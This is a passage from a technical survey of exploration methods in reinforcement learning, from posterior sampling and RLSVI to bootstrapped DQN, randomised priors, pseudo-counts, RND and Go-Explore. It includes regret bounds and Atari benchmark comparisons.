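| Treasure | Treasure | 0 | 0 |
| Treasure | Bomb | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| Bomb | Treasure | 0.99 | 0 |
| Bomb | Bomb | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the agent samples the belief that there is a bomb when there is actually treasure, it forgoes 0.99 in reward and sees nothing that would correct its mistake. The proof offsets this loss with the cases in which the agent was too optimistic and discovered its error.

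Osband and colleagues use this equality to prove that, for any prior, the expected regret of PSRL after K episodes is at most on the order of √(H³S²AK), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound applies to *Bayesian regret*, the average over tasks drawn from the prior, so regret can be much higher in tasks with low prior probability. In a task with a prior probability of one in a thousand, it could be up to a thousand times the average.

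### Random values instead of random models

PSRL needs a full model of the task and must solve a complete MDP before each episode. Agents in large tasks usually have no such model and instead estimate Q-values from features of the state and action. *Randomised least-squares value iteration* (RLSVI), which Zheng Wen introduced in 2014, lets these agents draw random Q-values directly.

RLSVI is a small change to least-squares value iteration, the method whose estimates stayed at zero in the chain with a distant reward. At each planning step, the agent goes through all its recorded moves. For the nth move, it has a row of features xₙ and a target

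yₙ = rₙ + max over a′ of Q(s′ₙ, a′),

where Q is the estimate from the planning step before. The ordinary method chooses the weights θ that minimise

(1/v) Σ (yₙ − xₙθ)² + (1/λ) ‖θ̄ − θ‖².

Here v is the assumed variance of the noise in the targets, θ̄ is the prior guess for the weights, and λ is the variance of that guess. Before fitting the weights, RLSVI adds a random number zₙ from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance v to each recorded reward, and replaces θ̄ with a random θ̂ that has mean θ̄ and variance λ. The agent then takes the action with the highest resulting Q-value at every step of the episode.

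Fitting weights to noisy data in this way turns out to be the same as drawing them from the Bayesian posterior, at least for a single linear regression. Let X be the matrix with rows xₙ, I the identity matrix, and P = XᵀX/v + I/λ. If the true weights have a Gaussian prior with mean θ̄ and variance λ, and each target equals xₙθ plus Gaussian noise of variance v, the posterior is Gaussian with

mean P⁻¹(Xᵀy/v + θ̄/λ) and covariance P⁻¹.

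The weights that RLSVI finds are

θ̃ = P⁻¹(Xᵀ(y + z)/v + θ̂/λ).

They are a linear function of Gaussian numbers, so they are Gaussian. Their mean is correct because z has mean zero and θ̂ has mean θ̄. Inside the brackets, Xᵀz/v has covariance XᵀX/v and θ̂/λ has covariance I/λ, which add up to P. Multiplying by P⁻¹ on both sides gives P⁻¹PP⁻¹ = P⁻¹, so the covariance is also correct.

When values are stored in a table, each weight is the value of one action in one state, and its variance after n tries is 1/(n/v + 1/λ). With v = λ = 1, the standard deviation is 1 for an untried action, 0.5 after three tries and 0.1 after 99. The agent therefore explores mainly where it has little data, without a separate count or bonus.

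The result is exact only for one regression with fixed targets. In RLSVI, the targets contain random values from the previous planning step, and taking the maximum over actions makes the final Q-values non-Gaussian. Osband and colleagues therefore present RLSVI as an approximation to posterior sampling.

### How noise reaches earlier states

Osband and colleagues use a task with four states and two actions, up and down, to explain why acting on one random belief for a whole episode leads to deep exploration. The agent has tried down in state 4 only once, but it has tried everything else so often that it knows the results almost exactly.

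With a table and no prior, each new Q-value is the average of the noisy targets recorded for that action. The noise averages out for actions with many targets, but the action "down" in state 4 has only one target, so all its noise remains.

Suppose the noise raises the value of that action by 2, which makes it the best action in state 4. If the action "down" in state 3 leads to state 4 half the time, its value with two steps left rises by 1. If an action in state 2 leads to state 3 half the time, its value with three steps left rises by 0.5, provided "down" is the best action in state 3. The agent already knows exactly where these earlier actions lead, but their sampled values still vary because of what it doesn't know about state 4. In episodes where the noise is high enough, the agent makes the whole trip.

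Negative noise has less effect on earlier states. If the noise lowers the value of down in state 4, the agent can plan to go up there instead, so the state's value falls no lower than the value of up. Random noise in the rewards therefore tends to make distant, poorly known states look better than they are.

The agent must use the same noise in every planning step. Suppose an agent that starts in state 1 is equally likely to reach state 4 at any of ten different times. If the recorded reward for down has the same noise at all ten times, the noise has its full effect on the value at state 1. If the agent drew new noise for each planning step, the noise would raise the action's estimated value at some times and lower it at others. Ignoring the choice between up and down, the average of ten independent draws has about a third of the standard deviation of one draw, so the value at state 1 would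 rarely be high enough for the agent to start the trip. This problem does not arise if each step of the episode has its own states and data.

The spread of RLSVI's sampled values reflects the agent's uncertainty about an action's average return, whereas *distributional reinforcement learning* methods estimate the whole distribution of the returns themselves. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a million pulls, its rewards still have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the agent's uncertainty about the average is only 0.0005. In the deep sea, the chest always gives the same return, but an agent that has never opened it doesn't know what that return is, so it still has reason to explore.

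### Regret bounds for RLSVI

Osband and colleagues prove a bound on the Bayesian regret of RLSVI with a table, under these conditions:

- Each step has its own S states, and rewards are 0 or 1.
- The probabilities of each reward and next state come from independent Dirichlet priors, each worth β imaginary observations, with β at least 3.
- The noise has variance v = 3H², the prior guess for every Q-value is H, and v/λ = β.

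Regret after K episodes is then at most

5βH³SA × √L₁ × L₂ + 2H²√(6SAK log(SA)),

where L₁ is log(1 + SAHK) and L₂ is log(1 + K/(SA)), or 1 if that is larger. The first term is roughly the cost of an initial phase in which the data come to outweigh the prior. With S = H = 10, A = 2, β = 3 and a billion episodes, the bound allows a loss of about 0.15 per episode, out of a possible total reward of 10. The leading term grows as √(H⁴SAK), which is √H above the best possible worst-case rate and the same as for UCBVI with a simple bonus.

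The proof shows that RLSVI's random values are "stochastically optimistic", roughly meaning that they are higher and more variable than the true values could be, given the data. Adding such quantities or taking their maximum preserves this property. The Bellman calculation consists of these operations, so optimism at the last step carries back to the first, and the usual argument for optimistic agents then applies on average.

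*Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) later proved bounds that hold for every task, not just on average over a prior. It allows noise with a standard deviation of up to about H^(3/2)√S, instead of √3 × H. As long as the agent's estimates are within their usual error margins, the best policy's sampled value is then at least its true value with probability at least 0.16. This is enough to bound regret because sampled values that exceed the true value this often can't be far below it on average unless they vary a lot. Their average shortfall is at most 1/0.16 (about six) times their typical upward variation, which shrinks with data.

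Agrawal, Chen and Jiang (2020), in *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, add a warm-up phase and clip the random values. Their worst-case regret bound is of order √(H⁵S²AK), which is H√S times the best possible rate. For a variant with d linear features, *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2019) proves regret of order H²d²√T after T steps, plus a term that does not grow with T. This bound does not depend on the number of states, but it requires features that describe both the task's rewards and its transitions well.

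### RLSVI in the deep sea

Osband and colleagues compared tabular RLSVI with UCRL2 and PSRL on a 10 × 10 deep sea, using five random versions of the grid with treasure and five with a bomb. PSRL had the lowest regret, followed by RLSVI and then UCRL2. They had tuned all three methods to learn faster in a deterministic task. For example, PSRL and UCRL2 counted every observed move ten times, and UCRL2 also used error margins ten times smaller than its theory requires. RLSVI started from a prior guess of 0 instead of the optimistic H in the theorem, which made almost no difference.

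Features should help more in larger grids, the setting RLSVI is meant for. In a 50 × 50 grid, Osband and colleagues gave the agent 50 random features for each row. They built the features so that some combination exactly matches the correct Q-values, whether the chest holds treasure or a bomb. RLSVI learned the task during the experiment, although the grid is far too large for dithering to work.

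The learning time was the first episode by which the average regret per episode had fallen to 0.5. In grids with treasure, it grew approximately as N², where N is the side length of the grid, so doubling N roughly quadrupled the learning time. It also grew in proportion to the number of features per row, up to about 2N features. A row has at most N states with two actions each, so features beyond 2N are redundant.

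The designer built a lot of helpful knowledge into these features, so the experiment shows that RLSVI can use good features but not that an agent will have them. When Osband and colleagues added random errors to the features in a 20 × 20 grid, RLSVI still learned when the errors were small but failed when they were too large. The errors made little difference with 40 features per row, which can represent almost any values.

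The amount of noise also mattered. In grids with noisy rewards, an agent whose v was smaller than the true variance sometimes settled on a bad policy and never opened the chest. A larger v only made learning slower. The *bootstrap* avoids the need to choose v by drawing recorded moves at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. In these tests, it did about as well as the best v.

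### Sampling against optimism

PSRL had already far outperformed UCRL2 in the 2013 experiments. One task was RiverSwim, which has six states in a row. Swimming left, with the current, always works and earns a small reward at the left end, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger reward. The other tasks were random MDPs with ten states and five actions. The table shows the total regret after 10,000 steps.

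| Task | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, episodes of 20 steps | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random MDPs, episodes of 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

The random MDPs came from PSRL's own prior, which gave it an advantage, but RiverSwim did not.

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, attribute the gap to the way UCRL2 adds up separate error margins, as the optimistic agent did in the five-state chain. The same thing happens across states that are alternatives to each other. In one of their examples, the agent makes no choices. It moves from a start state to one of many others with equal probability and collects that state's reward. Suppose there are 100 such states, the agent has visited each a hundred times, and its estimate of each reward has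 a typical error of 0.1. An optimistic agent that adds 0.1 to every estimate also overestimates the average by 0.1. But the errors are independent and mostly cancel, so the typical error of the average is only 0.01. The average under a random draw varies by about this much, because the draw makes some states look better and others worse.

PSRL gets this benefit by solving one MDP, whereas an optimistic algorithm that limits the errors jointly can be intractable even in bandits whose rewards depend linearly on features.

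They also prove that the Bayesian regret of PSRL is at most about twice the regret bound of any optimistic algorithm whose proof has the standard form. This result includes optimistic algorithms that nobody has found yet or that no computer could run. For tasks whose transition probabilities are the same at every step, they improve the earlier bound for PSRL by a factor of √S, to √(H³SAK), and conjecture that the true rate is √(H²SAK).

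To test this, they ran three algorithms on chains with N states and N steps, for N up to 100. Learning time grew roughly as N⁵ for UCRL2, as the known bound predicts, and roughly as N³ for PSRL, as the conjecture predicts. It grew as N⁴ for a variant of PSRL that adds Gaussian noise to each Q-value. This noise is based on the largest possible range of future values, while ordinary PSRL in effect adapts to how much those values actually vary.

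However, UCRL2 was a weak baseline. UCBVI, which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Osband and Rémi Munos introduced in 2017, also uses separate bonuses but avoids the extra factor of √S in the worst case. The remaining arguments for sampling concern easier tasks and agents that generalise between states.

Another reply is that bounds on Bayesian regret are generally weaker than worst-case bounds, as Osband and Van Roy acknowledge. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* notes that PSRL may learn inefficiently in some hard tasks, and that researchers have combined sampling with optimism to rule this out. One such algorithm, OPSRL, draws several models and acts on an optimistic combination of them.

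Theoretical work in 2026 strengthened the average-case argument for posterior sampling, but not the worst-case one. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the leading term of plain PSRL's Bayesian regret matches the best worst-case rate under any prior, including priors that link all the rewards and transitions. Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* that plain PSRL still has no worst-case bound, though it competes well with bonus-based methods in practice.

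### Experiments that neither method tries

Sampling and optimism both follow only policies that would be best in some plausible task, so they may never try the most informative policy.

Suppose a building has 1,024 closed rooms, and one of them holds a prize worth a reward of 1. In each episode, a robot can either open one room or read a notice that gives the prize's location but earns no reward. A sampling robot and an optimistic robot each assume the prize is in a particular room and open that room. Neither reads the notice, because reading it is not the best policy in any of the 1,024 possible tasks. Each takes about 512 episodes on average to find the prize, while a robot that reads the notice knows where the prize is after one episode.

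*Information-directed sampling*, which Daniel Russo and Van Roy proposed in 2014, can find such policies. It chooses the policy, or the random mixture of policies, with the lowest information ratio, which is the squared expected loss divided by the bits gained. Reading the notice loses 1 and gains 10 bits, so its ratio is 0.1. Opening a room loses almost 1 and gains about 0.011 bits on average, so its ratio is about 89. The robot therefore reads the notice. It would do so even if the notice were at the end of a long corridor, provided it applied the rule to policies for a whole episode. However, the agent has to estimate how much each policy would reveal. The ratio also doesn't depend on the number of episodes left, so the robot would read the notice even in the last one.

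Boone and colleagues use posterior sampling only to decide when to explore. Their algorithm, π₀-PSRL, computes the best policy for its average model and draws one random model. If the best policy for the random model is also optimal in the average model, the agent follows the policy it computed for the average model. Otherwise, it explores for one episode with a fixed policy π₀, which the designer chooses in advance.

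Their goal is *instance-dependent* regret, the regret in one particular task, which can be much lower than the worst case. In a fixed task, good algorithms have regret that grows only as log K. The constant in front depends on how hard it is to rule out "confusing" tasks, which look identical along the best policy but have a different best policy. Boone and colleagues prove that the regret of π₀-PSRL is, in the long run, at most log K times

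the largest value, over all confusing tasks, of (loss per episode of π₀) / (information per episode of π₀ against that task).

The proof assumes that the task has a single best policy and that π₀ can reach every state and action. It also requires a small amount of forced exploration.

The constant depends heavily on π₀. In a deep sea with a bomb and slightly noisy rewards, the confusing task is the one with treasure, and the agent can tell the two tasks apart only at the chest. If π₀ picks actions uniformly at random, it reaches the chest with probability 2⁻ᴺ, so the constant grows exponentially with N. A π₀ that usually moves right would avoid this, but the designer would have to know the direction in advance. Boone and colleagues leave open how an agent could choose π₀ as it learns.

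An agent that only has to find the best policy can ignore how much reward it loses while learning. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) studies this problem and cites a 2022 result that algorithms with low regret cannot be optimal for it in every task. Such algorithms spend most of their time on high-reward policies, even if trying other policies would identify the best one sooner.

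Their algorithm, PIPS, also starts with the best policy for the average model. It then draws models from a distribution somewhat wider than the posterior until it finds one in which this policy is not the best. The agent explores where the predictions of this "challenger" and the average model differ most. It plans a route there by using this difference as a reward, so it can look many steps ahead for information.

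Kone and Jamieson also prove a lower bound for tasks with a single best policy. To be wrong with probability of at most δ, any algorithm needs at least

log(1/(2.4δ)) / Γ

episodes on average. Γ is the information per episode that the best exploration policy gains against the alternative task that is hardest to rule out. If Γ is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the bound is about 373 episodes. PIPS reaches it in the limit of very small δ, and its computing time per episode grows only as S²AH, whereas some earlier methods had to list every possible policy.

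## Deep exploration with neural networks

RLSVI samples values with the help of features that a designer chooses in advance. A neural network learns its own features, so an agent that uses one can work directly from the pixels of a video game. The standard example is DQN, short for deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-values with a network Q(s, a; θ), where θ stands for its weights. DQN keeps its past moves in a memory, draws small batches from it and shifts the weights to bring Q(s, a; θ) closer to

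r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻).

Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, called the *target network*, which keeps the targets from changing at every update. DQN explores with epsilon-greedy, so it has the same exponential learning times.

### What a table provided

Optimistic agents rely on visit counts, but in an Atari video game, where each frame has 210 × 160 pixels, the same frame rarely comes up twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that the count for a state is then almost always zero, so it doesn't show how new the state is.

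Sampling agents need a posterior, but nobody can compute one exactly for a large network. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) shows that some popular approximations fail in simple ways. For example, *dropout* switches off random parts of the network and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty, but this spread is the same whether the agent has seen its data once or a thousand times.

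Other methods lose the uncertainty on its way back to earlier states. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 without a reward. If the agent is unsure of the value Y of state 2, it should be equally unsure of the value X of state 1. Several methods fit a distribution for X by minimising its expected squared distance from Y, and treat the two as independent:

E[ (X − Y)² ] = (mean of X − mean of Y)² + variance of X + variance of Y.

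The expression is smallest when the variance of X is zero. The agent becomes certain about state 1 however little it knows about state 2, so it has no reason to make the trip.

Generalisation causes a third problem. In a table, an action keeps its starting value until the agent tries it. Training a network on one state also changes its outputs for others, including states the agent has never seen. If every reward so far has been zero, the network may predict zero everywhere, which erases any optimistic starting values. Bellemare and colleagues gave DQN an optimistic start in five hard Atari games, but it helped only in Freeway and made little difference in the others.

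### One value estimate per episode

*Bootstrapped DQN*, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, carries posterior sampling over to networks. The lower layers of the network are shared, and K separate "heads" on top of them each produce a full set of Q-values. The agent works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, it picks one head at random.
2. Until the episode ends, it takes the action that this head values most.
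3. It stores each move with K random yes-or-no flags, which decide which heads may learn from it.
4. Each head learns from its own moves and towards its own target network.

Coordination over many steps comes from the second and fourth points. If one head happens to assign a high value to an untried action far along a chain, its own target network passes that value back to the start, much as the noise in RLSVI reaches earlier states. When the agent picks this head, it goes all the way along the chain to that action. No head has to start with the correct policy, which would be exponentially unlikely.

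To test this, Osband and colleagues used chains of N states in which each episode lasted N + 9 steps. An agent succeeded if it earned the best possible reward in a hundred episodes, within a limit of 2,000. Any agent without deep exploration needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, which exceeds 2,000 once N reaches 22. Bootstrapped DQN kept solving the task as the chains grew longer, but two variants with the same heads did not. One variant picked a new head at every step, and the other let the heads vote on each action.

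Bootstrapped DQN also worked when transitions were random. In a chain where moves to the right failed half the time, it had about the same regret as PSRL, even though only PSRL received the exact list of states. The state encoding mattered somewhat, as two out of ten runs with a less convenient encoding failed to learn a chain within 2,000 episodes.

On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN with ten heads reached human performance 30% faster than DQN on average, and its best scores were roughly similar to DQN's. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross rooms full of traps to find keys and treasure, its best score was only 100. It found the first key after 20 million frames but didn't learn properly from the experience, while DQN found no reward in 200 million frames.

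The flags were unnecessary in these games, since performance was about the same when every head learned from every move. The heads must have differed for other reasons, such as their random starting weights and separate target networks. Osband and colleagues warned that this diversity would not be enough in every task.

### Why the heads can agree too soon

The bootstrap makes the heads' value estimates differ by training each head on a different resample of the data. If every reward in the data is zero, every resample also contains only zeros. The heads then all predict a value of zero, even for states the agent has never visited.

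A small regression example shows the effect. Eleven data points are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and all have the value 0 except the last, which has the value 5. Bootstrapped networks disagree widely to the right of the data, because some were trained on samples that include the last point and others were not. To the left of the data, nearly all of them predict zero, although there is no more evidence there than on the right.

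*Randomised prior functions* prevent this. Each member of the ensemble adds a second network pₖ, whose random weights never change, to the network fₖ that it trains:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + pₖ(s, a).

Training fits the sum to the data. Suppose p₁ is 0.5 in a state where the agent has seen only zero reward. Training then sets f₁ to −0.5 there, so the sum is 0. In an unseen state, p₁ might be 0.8. Even if f₁ is also −0.5 in that state, the first member still values it at 0.3. Other members have different priors and value the state differently, some negatively. The agent visits the state in an episode where it follows a member that values the state highly enough. For linear models with Gaussian noise, adding a prior this way gives exact posterior samples, as does the random regression in RLSVI.

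Osband and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 networks on deep-sea grids from N = 5 to N = 60. The chest always held treasure, the labels were scrambled, and each agent had up to 500,000 episodes. All the ensembles did much better than epsilon-greedy, but only the one with added priors still learned on the large grids. Its learning time rose roughly as N³. At N = 60, an agent acting at random would need about 10¹⁸ episodes to reach the chest.

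Pulling each network's weights towards random starting values, which is equivalent to adding a prior in linear models, gave little or no benefit here. The size of the priors mattered in a second task, where a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The agent learned to stand still when its priors were small, and took longer to overcome their influence when they were large. With suitable priors, it was the only agent in the comparison to earn any positive reward.

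An exploration bonus based on the true visit counts did much worse than the priors on the deep-sea grids, whatever the size of the bonus. Osband and colleagues attribute this to the way separate bonuses pass uncertainty back over many steps. Another reason may be that a tabular optimist gives the highest value to untried actions, whereas a bonus added to recorded rewards affects only states the agent has already visited. The value given to an untried action then depends on how the network generalises.

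The deep sea later became part of bsuite, a standard set of small experiments that each test one core ability and can be made harder step by step (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*). *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) reports that, on bsuite's deep-sea test, an ensemble of 20 networks with randomised priors handles large grids, while soft Q-learning, which chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities, does not.

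### Noise in the weights or in the actions

An ensemble of 20 networks costs more to train than a single network. *Langevin sampling* offers another way to draw random values. It adds Gaussian noise to every training step:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + √(2ηT) ξ,

where L is the training loss, η the step size, ξ the noise and T a temperature that sets its strength. With small steps and enough time, the weights wander among settings that fit the data well, and visit each with a probability proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T). If the loss matches the agent's beliefs, this amounts to sampling from a posterior. *Langevin Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) continues this line of work by making uncertainty part of how the agent trains its *critic*, the network that estimates Q-values.

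The same mathematics can also produce plain dithering. *Direct Soft-Policy Sampling via Langevin Dynamics* (2026) applies the noisy steps to the action instead of the weights. The agent starts from a random action and refines it step by step, using the slope of the Q-value. The final action is a draw from the Boltzmann distribution for the agent's current estimates. This is useful when actions are continuous, like the forces on a robot's joints, because the agent needs no separate policy network. But the noise doesn't depend on which estimates are uncertain, so it doesn't lead the agent to carry out a long plan. Noise in the weights can do so if the sampled values stay much the same until the agent finishes the plan.

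### Counting states that never repeat

Bellemare and colleagues kept the idea of a bonus and replaced the count. Their agent trains a *density model*, which gives a probability to each frame according to how much it resembles earlier ones. Let ρ be the probability of a frame x before the model has trained on it, and ρ′ the probability straight afterwards. If the model were counting, with N̂ sightings of x among n̂ frames, these would be

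ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving the two equations gives the *pseudo-count*

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If a frame accounts for 10 of the first 1,000 frames, a model that counts exactly gives ρ = 0.01 and ρ′ = 11/1,001, and the formula returns 10. A model that generalises also gives a positive pseudo-count to a new frame that resembles earlier ones. A large jump from ρ to ρ′ means the frame was surprising, so its pseudo-count is low.

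In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. Bellemare and colleagues had an agent alternate between waiting and walking every 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side started near zero and then grew roughly in line with the true count, but it remained a fraction of that count. The ratios between pseudo-counts for different events were also inaccurate.

The agent receives a bonus of

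0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01),

which is 0.5 for a completely new frame, about 0.05 after one sighting and 0.005 after a hundred. The bonus itself measures only how new the present frame is. Coordination comes from Q-learning, which passes the bonus back to earlier states as in a table. To speed this up, the agent also learned from the total reward it went on to collect in each episode.

In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 by 100 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues also added the bonus to a policy-gradient method called A3C and tested it on 60 games. A3C failed to do clearly better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in ten with it.

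The method depends on the density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaces the original simple model with a neural network, and notes that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. Osband and colleagues make the more basic objection that the model learns which frames look alike, which may have little to do with the task. A new background can make a room look unfamiliar even though the agent has already learned what to do in it. In a task where rewards depend linearly on d features, an agent needs on the order of 10ᵈ measurements if it tries to cover the whole space to within a distance of 0.1, but only on the order of d if it explores to reduce its uncertainty about the rewards.

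### Prediction error as a bonus

*Random network distillation* (RND) measures novelty without a density model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) use two networks in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. The first has fixed random weights and turns each frame into a list of numbers. The second trains on the frames the agent sees to predict those numbers. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is small for frames like those it has trained on and usually larger for unfamiliar ones. The numbers are arbitrary and serve only as a target that the second network has to learn.

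Earlier agents received a bonus for failing to predict the next frame. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because it will never learn to predict the picture. RND avoids this "noisy TV" problem because its target is a fixed, deterministic function of the current frame. Burda and colleagues saw the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge when they used *sticky actions*, a standard test condition in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action. An agent with the older bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary.

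RND also relies on a learned value function to plan toward novel states. Burda and colleagues trained separate value estimates for bonuses and game rewards. The bonus estimate included bonuses earned after a game ended, so the only penalty for losing a life on the way to a new room was the time it took to get back. Even without game rewards, agents that used this estimate found more than half the rooms, and one found 21.

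With both kinds of reward and about two billion frames of training, RND averaged 8,152 points. PPO, a common policy-gradient method, still averaged 2,497 without the bonus, which shows that the start of the game is much easier than a large deep-sea grid. Burda and colleagues note that even a random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps.

Burda and colleagues also describe a problem that RND did not solve. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key can be used only once. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, giving up the immediate reward for opening two others. The RND agent rarely did this. Its discount factor for bonuses was 0.99, so a bonus 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its size. Raising the factor to 0.999 to make the agent look further ahead made it perform worse. Burda and colleagues conclude that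 RND can handle local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but cannot coordinate decisions over long periods.

### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore achieves coordination by remembering routes. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that other agents lose track of promising places they have found, or fail to get back to them because they keep adding random actions on the way. Their agent keeps an archive of the places it has reached, together with the best route to each, and repeats these steps:

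1. It picks a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It returns there without exploring, in the basic version by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions from there.
4. It adds any new places to the archive, and replaces a stored route if it has found a better one.

A "place" is a group of similar frames, which the program forms by shrinking each frame to a coarse grey image.

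This works on the combination lock because the random actions only have to find the next step. Take ten states and four actions, and suppose the agent picks a state from its archive uniformly at random and tries one random action there. With k states in the archive, it picks the farthest one and guesses correctly with probability 1/(4k), so the next advance takes 4k tries on average. The whole lock takes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220 tries on average, compared with about a million for an agent that always starts from the beginning.

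Being able to restore the game is a large advantage, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier report on the method, notes that standard planning algorithms with this ability still score nothing in Montezuma's Revenge because there are too many states to search.

The routes work only if the game responds exactly the same way each time, so in a second phase Ecoffet and colleagues used them as demonstrations to train a policy that could cope with sticky actions. The table shows average scores under sticky actions for four hard games. "Next-frame bonus" is the older kind of bonus that Burda and colleagues compared with RND.

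| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Next-frame bonus | 400 | 0 | 33 | 1,712 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 8,666 | 1,859 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 | 95,756 | 2,281 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 69,571 | 1,188 |

When the designers defined places by room, position, level and keys held, the average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. Another version, which trained a policy to return to the chosen place instead of restoring the game, scored 97,728, also using designer-defined places. Ecoffet and colleagues then applied the basic method to a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Neither PPO nor an agent with a count-based bonus for the same places found any reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore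 found solutions for all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

### Repeating a random action

A far simpler change to epsilon-greedy also helps in many games. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020), the agent picks a random action with probability ε, as usual, but then repeats it for n steps, where n is drawn at random with probability proportional to 1/n². About 61% of repetitions last a single step, 6% last at least ten and 1.2% last at least fifty.

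Suppose the same action always means right in a 50 × 50 deep-sea grid. An agent that explores at every step starts with this action in half of its episodes, and in 1.2% of those it repeats the action for at least fifty steps. It therefore reaches the chest in one long repetition about once in 160 episodes. An agent that chose each action separately would need about 10¹⁵ episodes.

This agent follows a course for many steps without any estimate of what it might learn at the end. Its success depends on an action having much the same effect everywhere. That is no longer true when the action labels are scrambled, so long repetitions reach the chest no more often on average than choosing each move at random. Dabney and colleagues also ran this test and found repetition no better than ordinary epsilon-greedy. Agents with randomised priors solved grids with the same kind of scrambling.

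In most video games, pushing the joystick right moves the player right in every room, so the assumption usually holds. Go-Explore also benefits from it, because its "random" actions in Atari games repeat the previous action 95% of the time.

### Gains on hard games and losses elsewhere

Critics object that elaborate exploration methods do well on the few games they were designed for and badly on the rest. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* by adding different bonuses to the same learner, Rainbow, an improved DQN. The newer bonuses brought no significant gain in Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games. In easier games, agents with a bonus sometimes did worse than agents using epsilon-greedy. Some of the progress credited to new bonuses may therefore have come from other differences between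 the agents.

Dabney and colleagues compared methods on 57 Atari games, using Rainbow and a larger agent called R2D2. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means human performance. The last column is the average shortfall from human level, where games at or above that level have a shortfall of zero.

| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 16.44 | 39.55 | 0.102 |
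| R2D2 with RND | 11.14 | 42.17 | 0.151 |
| R2D2 with bootstrapped heads | 16.62 | 37.69 | 0.096 |
| R2D2 with repeated actions | 17.77 | 40.16 | 0.077 |
| Rainbow | 2.03 | 8.82 | 0.139 |
| Rainbow with epsilon-greedy | 2.26 | 9.16 | 0.143 |
| Rainbow with pseudo-counts | 1.73 | 6.67 | 0.150 |
| Rainbow with repeated actions | 2.30 | 9.34 | 0.130 |

Exploration bonuses can hurt overall performance. RND lowered R2D2's median score by about a third, and pseudo-counts also lowered Rainbow's, although both bonuses often beat action repetition in the hard games. A bonus changes what the agent is trying to maximise, and the novelty it pursues may be useless. Burda and colleagues observed that once RND agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, the agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments remained rare in their experience.

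Adding bootstrapped heads did not cause this loss; the median stayed about the same. Each head estimates only the game's own reward, so the loss seems to come from adding novelty to the reward rather than from planning over many steps. However, the gain from the heads was also small, and small differences mean little with only three runs per R2D2 agent.

The median score is a weak measure of deep exploration. The usual list of hard-exploration Atari games has only seven entries, so an agent could master them all and barely change its median over 57 games. In many of the others, small rewards lead the player towards a good policy, and random actions are enough to find those rewards. Dabney and colleagues also ran their tests without sticky actions, so their agents could more easily repeat a lucky sequence.

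These comparisons date from 2016 to 2020, so they do not establish how the methods would rank with today's networks and training. Montezuma's Revenge is also a much less useful test now. Go-Explore passed the human record there using saved game states and places defined by hand, so a high score no longer shows that an agent can explore without such help. Deep-sea grids with scrambled labels are a stricter test.

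## When single-step random exploration is enough

Epsilon-greedy can need exponentially many episodes, yet DQN learned many Atari games with it, and similar noise has been enough to train real robots. Random noise guarantees that the agent eventually tries everything. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes epsilon-greedy as a simple way to secure this coverage, after which methods such as Q-learning converge under suitable assumptions. The exponential bounds describe how long coverage takes in the worst tasks. Many tasks are much easier, and several researchers have tried to measure how much easier.

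### How long a random walk takes to see everything

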